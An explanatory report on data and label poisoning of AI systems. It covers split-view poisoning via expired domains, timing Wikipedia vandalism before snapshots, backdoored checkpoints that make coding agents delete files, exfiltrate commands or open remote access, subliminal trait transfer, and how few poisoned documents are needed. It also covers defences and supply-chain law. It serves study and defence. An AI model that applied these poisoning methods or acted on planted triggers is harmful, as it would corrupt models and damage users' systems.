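# Data poisoning and label poisoning of AI systems, and whether supply-chain law can govern training data

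## How training data and labels shape a model, and what poisoning them means

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds or alters training data so that an AI model learns what the attacker wants. Label poisoning is data poisoning done through the labels, ratings or rankings that people attach to training examples. Both are possible because modern AI models learn their behaviour from examples, and the companies that build the models produce only a small part of those examples themselves. They copy most from websites, download others from public collections, buy some from contractors and generate a growing number with other models.

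Poisoning attacks are older than chatbots. The US standards body, NIST (2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for spotting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Far more people have a chance to poison a chatbot, because it learns from much of the public web and then from the judgement of many paid strangers, while those earlier programs learned from a narrow range of network traffic or email.

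### One chatbot, from web pages to ratings

A company building a chatbot starts with a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the output is gibberish. To train the network, the company repeatedly gives it examples and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output moves closer to those examples.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is almost 0 when p is close to 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This stage needs no labellers because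 the right answer is always the next token in the text. But the procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, and a sentence written by an attacker changes the weights in the same way as a sentence from an encyclopedia.

NIST cites an estimate that a network with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would take about 60,000 years to read that much. The text comes from website owners, forum posters, journalists and Wikipedia editors, few of whom think of themselves as suppliers. Archives and data-set publishers gather their pages. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and each developer then downloads the contents again.

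At this scale, programs do nearly all the checking. They discard duplicates, spam and pages full of offensive words, and staff look at samples. Outsiders can check even less. *Poison the Well*, a 2023 policy paper by Falk and Brown from Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre (CSCRC), cited an observation by NIST researchers that most companies developing large language models, the kind behind chatbots, do not publish detailed information about their data sets.

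After pretraining, the network can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions, and may well follow a question with more questions. The company therefore fine-tunes it on a much smaller collection of prompts, each with a good answer. Some of these examples are written by staff and contractors, some are generated by an existing model on the company's instructions, and some come from public data sets. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 100,000 such data sets on the file-sharing site Hugging Face alone. Because the fine-tuning collection is small, reviewers can read a fair share of it and check it more closely than the pretraining data, but each example also makes up a larger share of the whole.

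Preference training, a further kind of fine-tuning, uses comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer A a score r(A). Training usually assumes that a labeller prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give an even chance and a two-point lead gives A an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labellers' choices. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

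A rating can affect answers that no labeller ever saw, because the reward model generalises from it. Ratings are also hard to check, because honest people disagree about which of two answers is better, and a dishonest choice looks much like a difference of taste. Companies can give the same pair to several labellers and compare their choices, but this costs more.

The sequence NIST describes comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Developers now use models for some of the rating, and they also train chatbots on mathematics and programming tasks that software can mark. Somebody still has to build the rating model or write the marking software, and mistakes in either affect the chatbot as a labeller's mistakes would.

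Much of the human work happens at outsourcing firms. Falk and Brown name Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela among the countries where large technology companies send labelling, and cite an estimate that about two million people do such work in the Philippines. Their best-documented case, reported by *Time* magazine, involves a firm in Kenya. From November 2021, OpenAI sent the firm tens of thousands of text snippets, some describing extreme abuse, which workers labelled for about US$2 an hour. The labels were used in a separate system that detects offensive material and removes it from ChatGPT, not to teach ChatGPT how to answer. Such filters are also part of the product and depend entirely on labels.

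A business that buys the chatbot, or adapts it with its own data, is far removed from the origins of this material. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by an innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, puts data sources, labelling, cleaning and record-keeping in a single layer of a supply chain that also includes chips, cloud services and ready-made models. At its workshop, 78 per cent of participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its own AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure is an indication at best, though the respondents had a professional interest in the question.

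### Where poisoning begins and ends

Fendley and colleagues describe a poisoned example as a modified version of an ordinary training pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the output the model should learn to give. The attacker applies a trigger function T to the input and a label-changing function L to the output, which turns the pair into (T(x), L(y)). For example, T might add an odd phrase to a customer's question, and L might replace the correct answer with an advertisement. A model trained on enough of these pairs will respond with an advertisement when a question contains the phrase and answer normally otherwise.

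Either function may leave its part of the example unchanged. If T leaves the input unchanged, the attacker only changes the label. If the label stays correct and only the input changes, researchers call the attack clean-label poisoning, which is harder to catch because a reviewer who compares the example with its label finds nothing wrong. The distinction hardly applies in pretraining, where each token in a page serves as the label for the tokens before it, so whoever controls the page controls both inputs and labels.

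Ordinary mistakes can do similar damage, but poisoning is deliberate. Falk and Brown describe data poisoning as the input of "malicious, biased or incorrect data". Without the word "attack" in the same passage, that description would also cover accidental errors and bias, which are common online. A tired labeller's mistakes tend to be scattered and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker picks examples that all push the model the same way. But bias also pushes one way, and a data set that under-represents some group can skew a model as much as sabotage would. Nobody can tell from a single wrong label whether a mistake, bias or an attack produced it.

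Poisoning also differs from attacks on a finished model, such as a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that a chatbot ignores its restrictions. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same chatbot.

Planted web pages are easy to confuse with data poisoning. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before they answer, and give the model what they find along with the question. An attacker who plants a false page, or hides instructions in a page, can corrupt the answer without touching the training data. NIST classes this as indirect prompt injection, although one version is called "knowledge base poisoning". The same page may mislead a chatbot that looks it up today and enter another model's pretraining data next year. Taking the page down stops chatbots from looking it up, but doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

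### What attackers are after

NIST maintains the standard vocabulary for these attacks. Falk and Brown used a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* that Oprea and Vassilev (2023) released for comment in March 2023. The latest final edition, from March 2025, keeps the same four categories of poisoning. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and will take comments until 18 December. The new draft focuses on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

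Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse until it is useless. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Damage this broad usually shows up in routine accuracy tests.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs but not on others. For example, a malware scanner may learn to classify one particular file as safe. Routine tests will probably miss the change because they are unlikely to include that file.

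Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The classic example is an image classifier that recognises stop signs correctly unless the sign has a certain sticker on it. According to NIST, the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input, to present the trigger. With a language model, the attacker may not need to influence the input, because ordinary users will type the trigger themselves if it is a common name. Backdoor poisoning can also overlap with targeted poisoning. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning in chatbots is a model that gives bad summaries whenever a query contains a particular word, which on the usual definition is a backdoor.

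Model poisoning means tampering with the model itself. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model and send back changes to its weights. A compromised device can send back doctored changes. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model that contains a backdoor.

The first three categories describe the effect that the attacker wants, but the last, model poisoning, describes what the attacker tampers with and can produce any of those effects. Falk and Brown list all four as types of data poisoning, but the 2025 edition uses that term only for attacks that insert or modify training examples. The distinction matters for regulation because even a perfect record of where every training example came from would not show that somebody had altered the weights afterwards. Security teams have to watch for both kinds of attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues,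 2026), a Microsoft study of AI coding assistants, covers both poisoned data sets and poisoned copies of models.

### Two measures

Studies of poisoning mainly report two numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose the imaginary company fine-tunes its chatbot on 20,000 examples, and an attacker has planted 100 of them, a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent. A tester then asks the finished chatbot 200 questions containing the trigger and gets the attacker's answer 170 times, an attack success rate of 85 per cent. The tester should also ask the same questions without the trigger. If the attacker's answer appears only four times, or 2 per cent, the trigger is causing it, but if it appears 160 times, the chatbot is mostly giving that answer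 for some other reason. A careful attacker also wants to preserve the chatbot's performance on everything else, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance, because a visible drop would make the company suspicious.

If the company then enlarges its collection to 2 million examples and the attacker's 100 stay the same, the poisoning rate falls to 0.005 per cent. This growth protects against the attack only if success depends on the rate rather than the number of poisoned examples, because the attacker would then have to plant more material as the data set grows.

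Both measures depend on choices that studies make differently. A poisoning rate may count documents or tokens, and a few very long documents can be a small share of the documents but a large share of the tokens. Success is simple to score when the attack is meant to make a classifier pick the wrong category. When the attacker wants a chatbot to be insulting or to favour a product, researchers have to decide which answers count as a success, and a lenient rule yields a higher success rate from the same answers. NIST complains that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because studies don't share assumptions and methods.

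Falk and Brown brought supply-chain law into the subject in 2023. They connected the security problem of poisoning to the working conditions of the people who label data, and proposed using Australia's Modern Slavery Act to find out where AI systems and their training data come from. The Act requires large companies to report each year on the risk of serious exploitation in their supply chains.

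## How poisoned material gets into training sets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and studied the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider with little money could get poisoned material into the data. Someone who posts poisoned pages around the web can only hope that a crawler, the software that collects pages, picks them up. The paper describes two attacks in which the attacker knows beforehand which page or image a developer will collect. Neither attack requires a labeller's help or access to the developer's computers.

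### Expired web addresses

Many large collections of captioned images are published as lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive and distributing them might breach copyright or privacy law. Developers download the images themselves. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 400 million images this way. The list stays the same, but the owner of each website can change the image at any time, so a developer may download a different image from the one the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

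Some of these websites are cheap to take over because people rent domain names. When the holder stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what appears at every old address under it. The new holder doesn't need to know when a developer will download the data set, since every later download fetches the new content.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten data sets. They found that 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains, as were 6.48 per cent of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. New data sets have the problem too. On the day COYO-700M came out, someone could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for US$1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year the publisher took to assemble the list.

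By the study's best-known figure, US$60 at July 2023 prices would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M. The US$60 covers only the domain names, and the attacker would still have to make poisoned images that had the desired effect.

The researchers bought six domains from each data set and logged who requested the missing images. They counted a visitor as downloading a data set only if it requested images from all six of that data set's domains, including at least 90 per cent of the images the data set listed there, and if at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for images in that data set. For one data set, only 64 of the 2,401 internet addresses that requested images in a typical month passed this test. Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that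 they could have poisoned. Their server returned a "not found" error for every request, so they poisoned none of the downloads.

The purchases and downloads were real, but the researchers poisoned only their own copy of LAION-400M. A buyer of domains can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, so the researchers looked for domains that hosted images with useful captions and would have cost US$1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the data set, and trained an image classifier on the result. The classifier put a chosen picture in the attacker's category 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene more than 90 per cent of the time.

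The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already tried the attack, but found no malicious replacements in either CC3M or LAION-400M. In CC3M, an older data set for which they had the original images, one domain had changed owners and its images had changed, but the new owner was showing advertisements. For LAION-400M, they had to rely on comparing numerical summaries of the images and inspecting a sample of the domains.

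The researchers proposed using a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes at all. The publisher records a hash for each image, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. The publishers of six of the data sets adopted this, and the researchers added a checking option to the downloading program that made about three-quarters of the requests they saw.

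Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the others. A developer who accepts only matching images therefore discards well over half of those available to exclude an attack that nobody has yet seen. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass the check.

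Developers also have to check their downloads against the hashes. PubFig and another old collection of faces already had hashes when the study began, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three large data sets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

### Wikipedia just before it is copied

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site and instead offers complete snapshots for download, which many language models have been trained on. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site within minutes, but if the program making the snapshot copies the article first, the snapshot keeps the vandalised version. An attacker can edit an article shortly before the program copies it, which Carlini and colleagues call front-running.

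It was easy to predict when Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, would copy a given article. It began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress. The program went through articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so if it reached an article seven hours after starting, it would probably take about seven hours to reach it the next time. Most predictions were within 30 minutes of the researchers' later estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about as much.

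To work out how long a bad edit would last, the researchers went through 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history. About 32 per cent of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attack succeeds if the edit is still there when the program copies the article. The researchers averaged the chance of this over all articles and estimated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits to the English edition would end up in the snapshot.

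That is about a one-in-fifteen chance for a single edit to a given article, and an attacker who cares about one article can try again. The figure doesn't mean that someone could poison 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, because Wikipedia blocks vandals and limits how fast people can edit. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight, but their estimates of when the program would arrive allowed for the worst case.

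Smaller Wikipedia editions are often more exposed. Across 35 languages other than English, the estimated share of an edition that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. The snapshot program finishes a small edition quickly, so its timing varies less. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because there is less other text.

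Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought it would be wrong to vandalise it for research. The evidence for front-running is therefore a calculation from public records, while the evidence for split-view poisoning includes actual purchases and downloads.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to Wikimedia's snapshots. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5 per cent of articles would be safe from a single badly timed edit, given that vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. Moderators would catch 90 per cent of vandalism in a day, compared with 50 per cent in five minutes. Neither change would help against a false statement so plausible that no moderator notices it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged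 the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots comparable to the image data sets' adoption of hashes.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" offers few defenses for the open web as a whole. An archive of billions of pages has no moderators and no trusted original to compare it with. A developer could require a claim or an image-caption pair to appear on many separate sites before accepting it, but an attacker could set up many sites.

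Later work has extended the threat from classifiers to agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of poison in pretraining data, declarations and demonstrations, and designed an attack that leads an agent to run the attacker's code.

### Shared data sets and ready-made models

Developers who fine-tune a model often download the training examples from a public site. Many also download the model as a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its weights. Hugging Face alone had 3.27 million public model pages in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

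Uploading a model to Hugging Face takes little more than an account. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account posted a fake version of a well-known model containing password-stealing software, and that Hugging Face disabled the account's pages the same day. A scanner has some chance of recognising ordinary malware like this in a model's files, but in a poisoned checkpoint the harmful behaviour is in the weights. The publisher fine-tunes a popular open model on data that includes poison and uploads the result as, say, an improved programming assistant. People who download it get the weights but usually not the data.

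Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explain. Further training may not remove it either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites research in which backdoors survived after other people adapted the model to new tasks.

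In two November 2026 publications, Microsoft researchers examined what this could mean for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich and colleagues, 2026) describes how both poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints can make an agent run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an attack through a checkpoint works. It is a joint study by Microsoft and Northeastern University and shares three authors with the first paper.

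A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests to read files, edit them or run commands. A backdoored chatbot can only write something harmful, but a backdoored coding agent can do whatever the user's permissions allow. Syros and colleagues tried three kinds of harm. One poisoned model deleted the user's working folder, another installed a hook to send the user's commands to the attacker, and a third opened the computer to remote control.

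The researchers used two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, that are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They fine-tuned each on about 2,400 solved programming tasks, plus poisoned examples in which the agent came across a trigger in material it read while working and responded with a harmful command. Each poisoned example had a matching clean example without the trigger, which taught the model to react to the trigger and not to the surrounding context. The researchers then hid the trigger in five real open-source projects and gave the agents harmless tasks in those projects.

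The attack succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of trials on these unfamiliar projects when poisoned examples made up a quarter of the training data. It succeeded in 33 to 63 per cent when they made up a sixth, and never when they made up a twelfth or less. Syros and colleagues give higher poisoning rates for the same experiments because they leave the clean twins out of the total. The harmful command appeared without the trigger in only one of the twelve conditions.

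An outsider who adds a few examples to a popular data set could hardly reach such rates. The publisher of a checkpoint can, because they control all the fine-tuning. Someone who publishes an entire small data set and persuades others to train on it could too, but they would have less control over the training. These results are therefore stronger evidence about poisoned checkpoints than about poisoned data sets.

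Poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary work, which might have put users off. On a standard test of repairing real software, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9 to 38.1 per cent. The researchers then trained it briefly by reinforcement learning on normal tasks, and its score rose to 40.9 per cent while the attack still succeeded 96 per cent of the time. On a test of command-line work, the poisoned model scored 35.6 per cent and the original 31.0 per cent, so a user comparing scores might well have chosen the poisoned one. The larger model recovered less and still scored below its original on both tests, mainly because it ran out of time more often.

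The attack was less reliable outside Claude Code, the harness in which the researchers had produced the training examples. It worked in 91 to 97 per cent of trials there, but in 74 to 77 per cent in a harness called Pi and 37 to 63 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. It also depended on the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. In the poisoned examples, this reasoning included a remark about the trigger. When the researchers removed these remarks, success on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Someone reading the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, though the researchers had not tried to disguise the remarks.

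Syros and colleagues conclude that training a model further on harmless tasks is not an effective defence, and they expect untrusted models to remain a significant risk for people who run agents on their own machines. No established procedure can certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that companies document where each checkpoint came from, including any earlier checkpoint it was built from, and verify its digital signature before using it. A signature can confirm who published the weights, but a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned model.

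Backdooring a model by editing its weights directly requires no poisoned data and can take very few changes. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a capable agent model that researchers backdoored by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a network. Advanced agents could find the edits.

Data can also change after a company has collected it. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that compromised data-cleaning software could silently alter a training set, as could anyone with write access to its storage. Different teams often handle pretraining, fine-tuning and release, and the model is kept in storage between these stages.

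### Training data that models write

Developers increasingly have one model, the teacher, write training examples for another, the student. For the ordinary part of their experiment, Syros and colleagues had a much larger Qwen model solve the 2,400 programming tasks, then trained the small models on its solutions.

After fine-tuning, the small models ran out of time more often. On the software-repair test, the larger student's time-outs doubled from 46 to 92. Syros and colleagues suspect that the students had picked up the teacher's tendency to reason at length along with its programming skills. The effect was unintended and did no great harm, and a reader of the training examples could at least have seen how long they were.

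A model's traits can also pass to another model through data that shows no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher they had made generally hostile, and filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations. On some neutral questions, the student gave hostile or harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Code and written reasoning also carried traits.

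The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden meaning that every model could learn. A short calculation helps explain why. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small step of training the student to copy them, under a squared-error measure, moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher's weights, or at worst at right angles to that direction, even if the outputs have nothing to do with owls. If the two models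 start from different weights, the calculation no longer applies.

The calculation covers one small training step, and real training takes many large ones, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size. The need for a shared starting point offers only limited protection, because companies often use a larger or earlier version of their own model as the teacher, and thousands of public models descend from the same few open ones. However, a teacher and student of different sizes can't start from identical weights, even if they belong to the same family.

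A backdoor is harder to pass from teacher to student than the broad traits Cloud and colleagues studied, such as a preference or general hostility. A backdoored teacher behaves normally without the trigger, so its ordinary answers contain no example of the behaviour. If the trigger occurs in the prompts, the teacher will write poisoned examples, and a student trained on them can learn both the trigger and the response. The trigger is more likely to occur by chance if it is a common name than if it is a string of random characters. The experiment with owls does not show whether a backdoor can also pass through answers to prompts without the trigger.

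An attacker can poison training data by tampering with the environment a teacher model works in, without altering the model itself. To train agents, developers record a teacher model as it browses websites or uses software, and keep the records of successful work as examples. Someone who controls one of those websites can plant text that changes what the teacher does. The text is a prompt injection when the teacher reads it, and becomes data poisoning when the developer trains a student model on the record.

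### Who controls each route

Supply-chain laws generally work through a company's dealings with its suppliers, so it matters whether the person who controls an entry point deals with the developer at all. The usual arrangements are listed below, though particular companies may have made others.

| Route | Who controls what enters | Agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Image at a listed address | Whoever holds the domain when the developer downloads it | None; the holder's contract is with a domain registrar |
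| Wikipedia snapshot | Any editor, until a moderator intervenes; Wikimedia controls the timing | A public licence to reuse the text, but no supply contract |
| Other web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post there | Usually none, unless the developer has bought a licence from the site |
| Shared data set or checkpoint | The person who uploaded it, and the people whose data or models that person used | A public licence; both sides also accept the hosting site's terms |
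| Stored data and cleaning software | Staff, contractors and the software's authors | Employment or service contracts, but often only a public licence for the software |
| Data from another company's model | The company that trained the model, and anyone who poisoned its training | A service contract if the developer pays for access; a public licence if it downloaded the model |
| Data from the developer's own model | The developer, and anyone who poisoned the model or the websites it used | None needed within the company, and usually none with the outsiders |

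A public licence creates only a weak legal link between an AI developer and the people who supplied the material. It lets anyone use the material on certain conditions, and most such licences disclaim any promise about its quality. On Wikipedia, for example, each editor licenses their text directly to whoever reuses it, so a developer has a legal link even to an anonymous editor who vandalised an article. The licence requires the developer to credit the source, but it does not require the editor to tell the truth.

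When a dataset is a list of web addresses and one of the domains expires, the developer can identify the list's publisher, but neither of them has a contract with the domain's new holder, and the publisher may never learn that the domain changed hands. A site that hosts models has more control, because uploaders must accept its terms and it can remove what they upload, but it doesn't normally check how they trained their models.

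A developer that pays for another company's model has a contract with an identifiable supplier, but that supplier may have trained the model on web pages from people it has never dealt with. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that having so many parties involved makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

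## How many poisoned examples it takes to change a model

An attacker who gets material into a training set by one of these routes still needs enough of it to change the model. Experiments published since 2025 show that for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than the poisoning rate, which is their share of the training data. The results are less consistent for attacks with other aims. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a rate, which suggested that models trained on more data were safer.

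### The attacker's optimisation problem

In formal terms, the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to minimise A(w(P)), where w(P) is the w that minimises E(w, D ∪ P)

The attacker adds a set P of at most k poisoned examples to the developer's clean data D. The developer solves the inner problem by training on the combined data, D ∪ P, to find the weights w that minimize the training error E. The resulting model is w(P). The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P to minimize A, a loss that is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The number of examples an attack takes is the smallest k that lets the attacker push A low enough.

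For a backdoor, A could be:

A(w) = average of −log p(y′ | T(x)) + λ × average of −log p(y | x)

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the attacker's output y′ on inputs that contain the trigger. The second is small when the model still gives the normal output y on ordinary inputs. λ is the weight the attacker puts on staying hidden.

Attackers rarely try to solve this problem, because comparing two candidate sets of poison exactly would require training a model on each. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, needed about 100 hours of processor time to train a single modest image model, and a large language model takes far more. An outsider also doesn't know most of the terms in the formula. In the attack that Hu and colleagues designed, the attacker doesn't know the clean data, the model's architecture or the training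 settings.

Researchers therefore design poisoned examples by rule of thumb. To make a model classify a chosen picture as a basketball, Carlini and Terzis attached existing captions containing the word "basketball" to the picture. The attack worked even though some of the captions described a hoop on the side of a house. Results like this show how many examples were enough for one simple design, and a better design might need fewer.

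### 250 documents

The main evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and ran every combination three times.

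The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers then had the models continue 300 new texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a perplexity of 50 means each token is about as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they found the text noticeably degraded.

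With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this attack could be anywhere in that range.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoning rate 0.00016 per cent. A rate of 0.01 per cent would be 26 million tokens, or about 15,500 such documents. The same arithmetic for each size shows how far the rate and the number diverge:

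| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed for a rate of 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 700 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 2,400 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 8,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 15,500 |

The poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

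Commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody can be sure that the pattern holds for them. If it did, 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, and would make up about 0.000004 per cent of its training data.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took a published copy of Pythia, an open model, saved halfway through its pretraining, and continued the pretraining with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever percentage of the data was poisoned. The poisoned examples were less effective when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each adjustment to the model's weights. The number of adjustments that involve poisoned examples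 therefore seems to matter as well as the number of poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80 per cent success rate, in data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

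The number of poisoned examples needed rises slightly with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size, so increasing the data set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five. They warn that other curves could fit just as well. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, mattered much more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

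### Where the figure of 0.01 per cent comes from

Two years before this study, Falk and Brown discussed the danger that someone might pay or pressure workers to mislabel text for large language models. They wrote that research showed an attacker needs to poison only 0.01 per cent of training data. Their footnote cites Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains and Wikipedia, which took the figure from Carlini and Terzis.

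Carlini and Terzis measured how many poisoned examples it takes to change CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They added a small patch to 300 images, gave them misleading captions and put them in a collection of 3 million. The trained model then classified new images with the patch as the attacker's chosen category about half the time. The experiment did not test language models, or paid labelling, since the captions came from the web.

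It also does not describe image models in general. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that attacks on classifiers trained on labelled images usually require poisoning 1 to 10 per cent of the data. Carlini and Terzis needed far less than 0.01 per cent for a less ambitious attack on CLIP, which aimed to get one particular picture misclassified. Three poisoned examples in 3 million gave them a 40 per cent chance of success.

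The 2021 paper also contains early evidence that the number of poisoned images matters more than the poisoning rate. Carlini and Terzis held the number at 300 and varied the size of the collection from 50,000 to 3 million. The rate fell from 0.6 to 0.01 per cent, but the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the collection passed a million.

As a general threshold, 0.01 per cent is too high for some attacks and too low for others. It is about 60 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed to poison their largest model. But in a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples, it would be two examples, and the attack on GPT-3.5 took at least 50.

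### Harder aims

Outputting gibberish or German is harmless, and Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because they could measure them during pretraining. They tested only one harmful behaviour, complying with dangerous requests, and only in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command, which is closer to what a real attacker might want from poisoning pretraining data.

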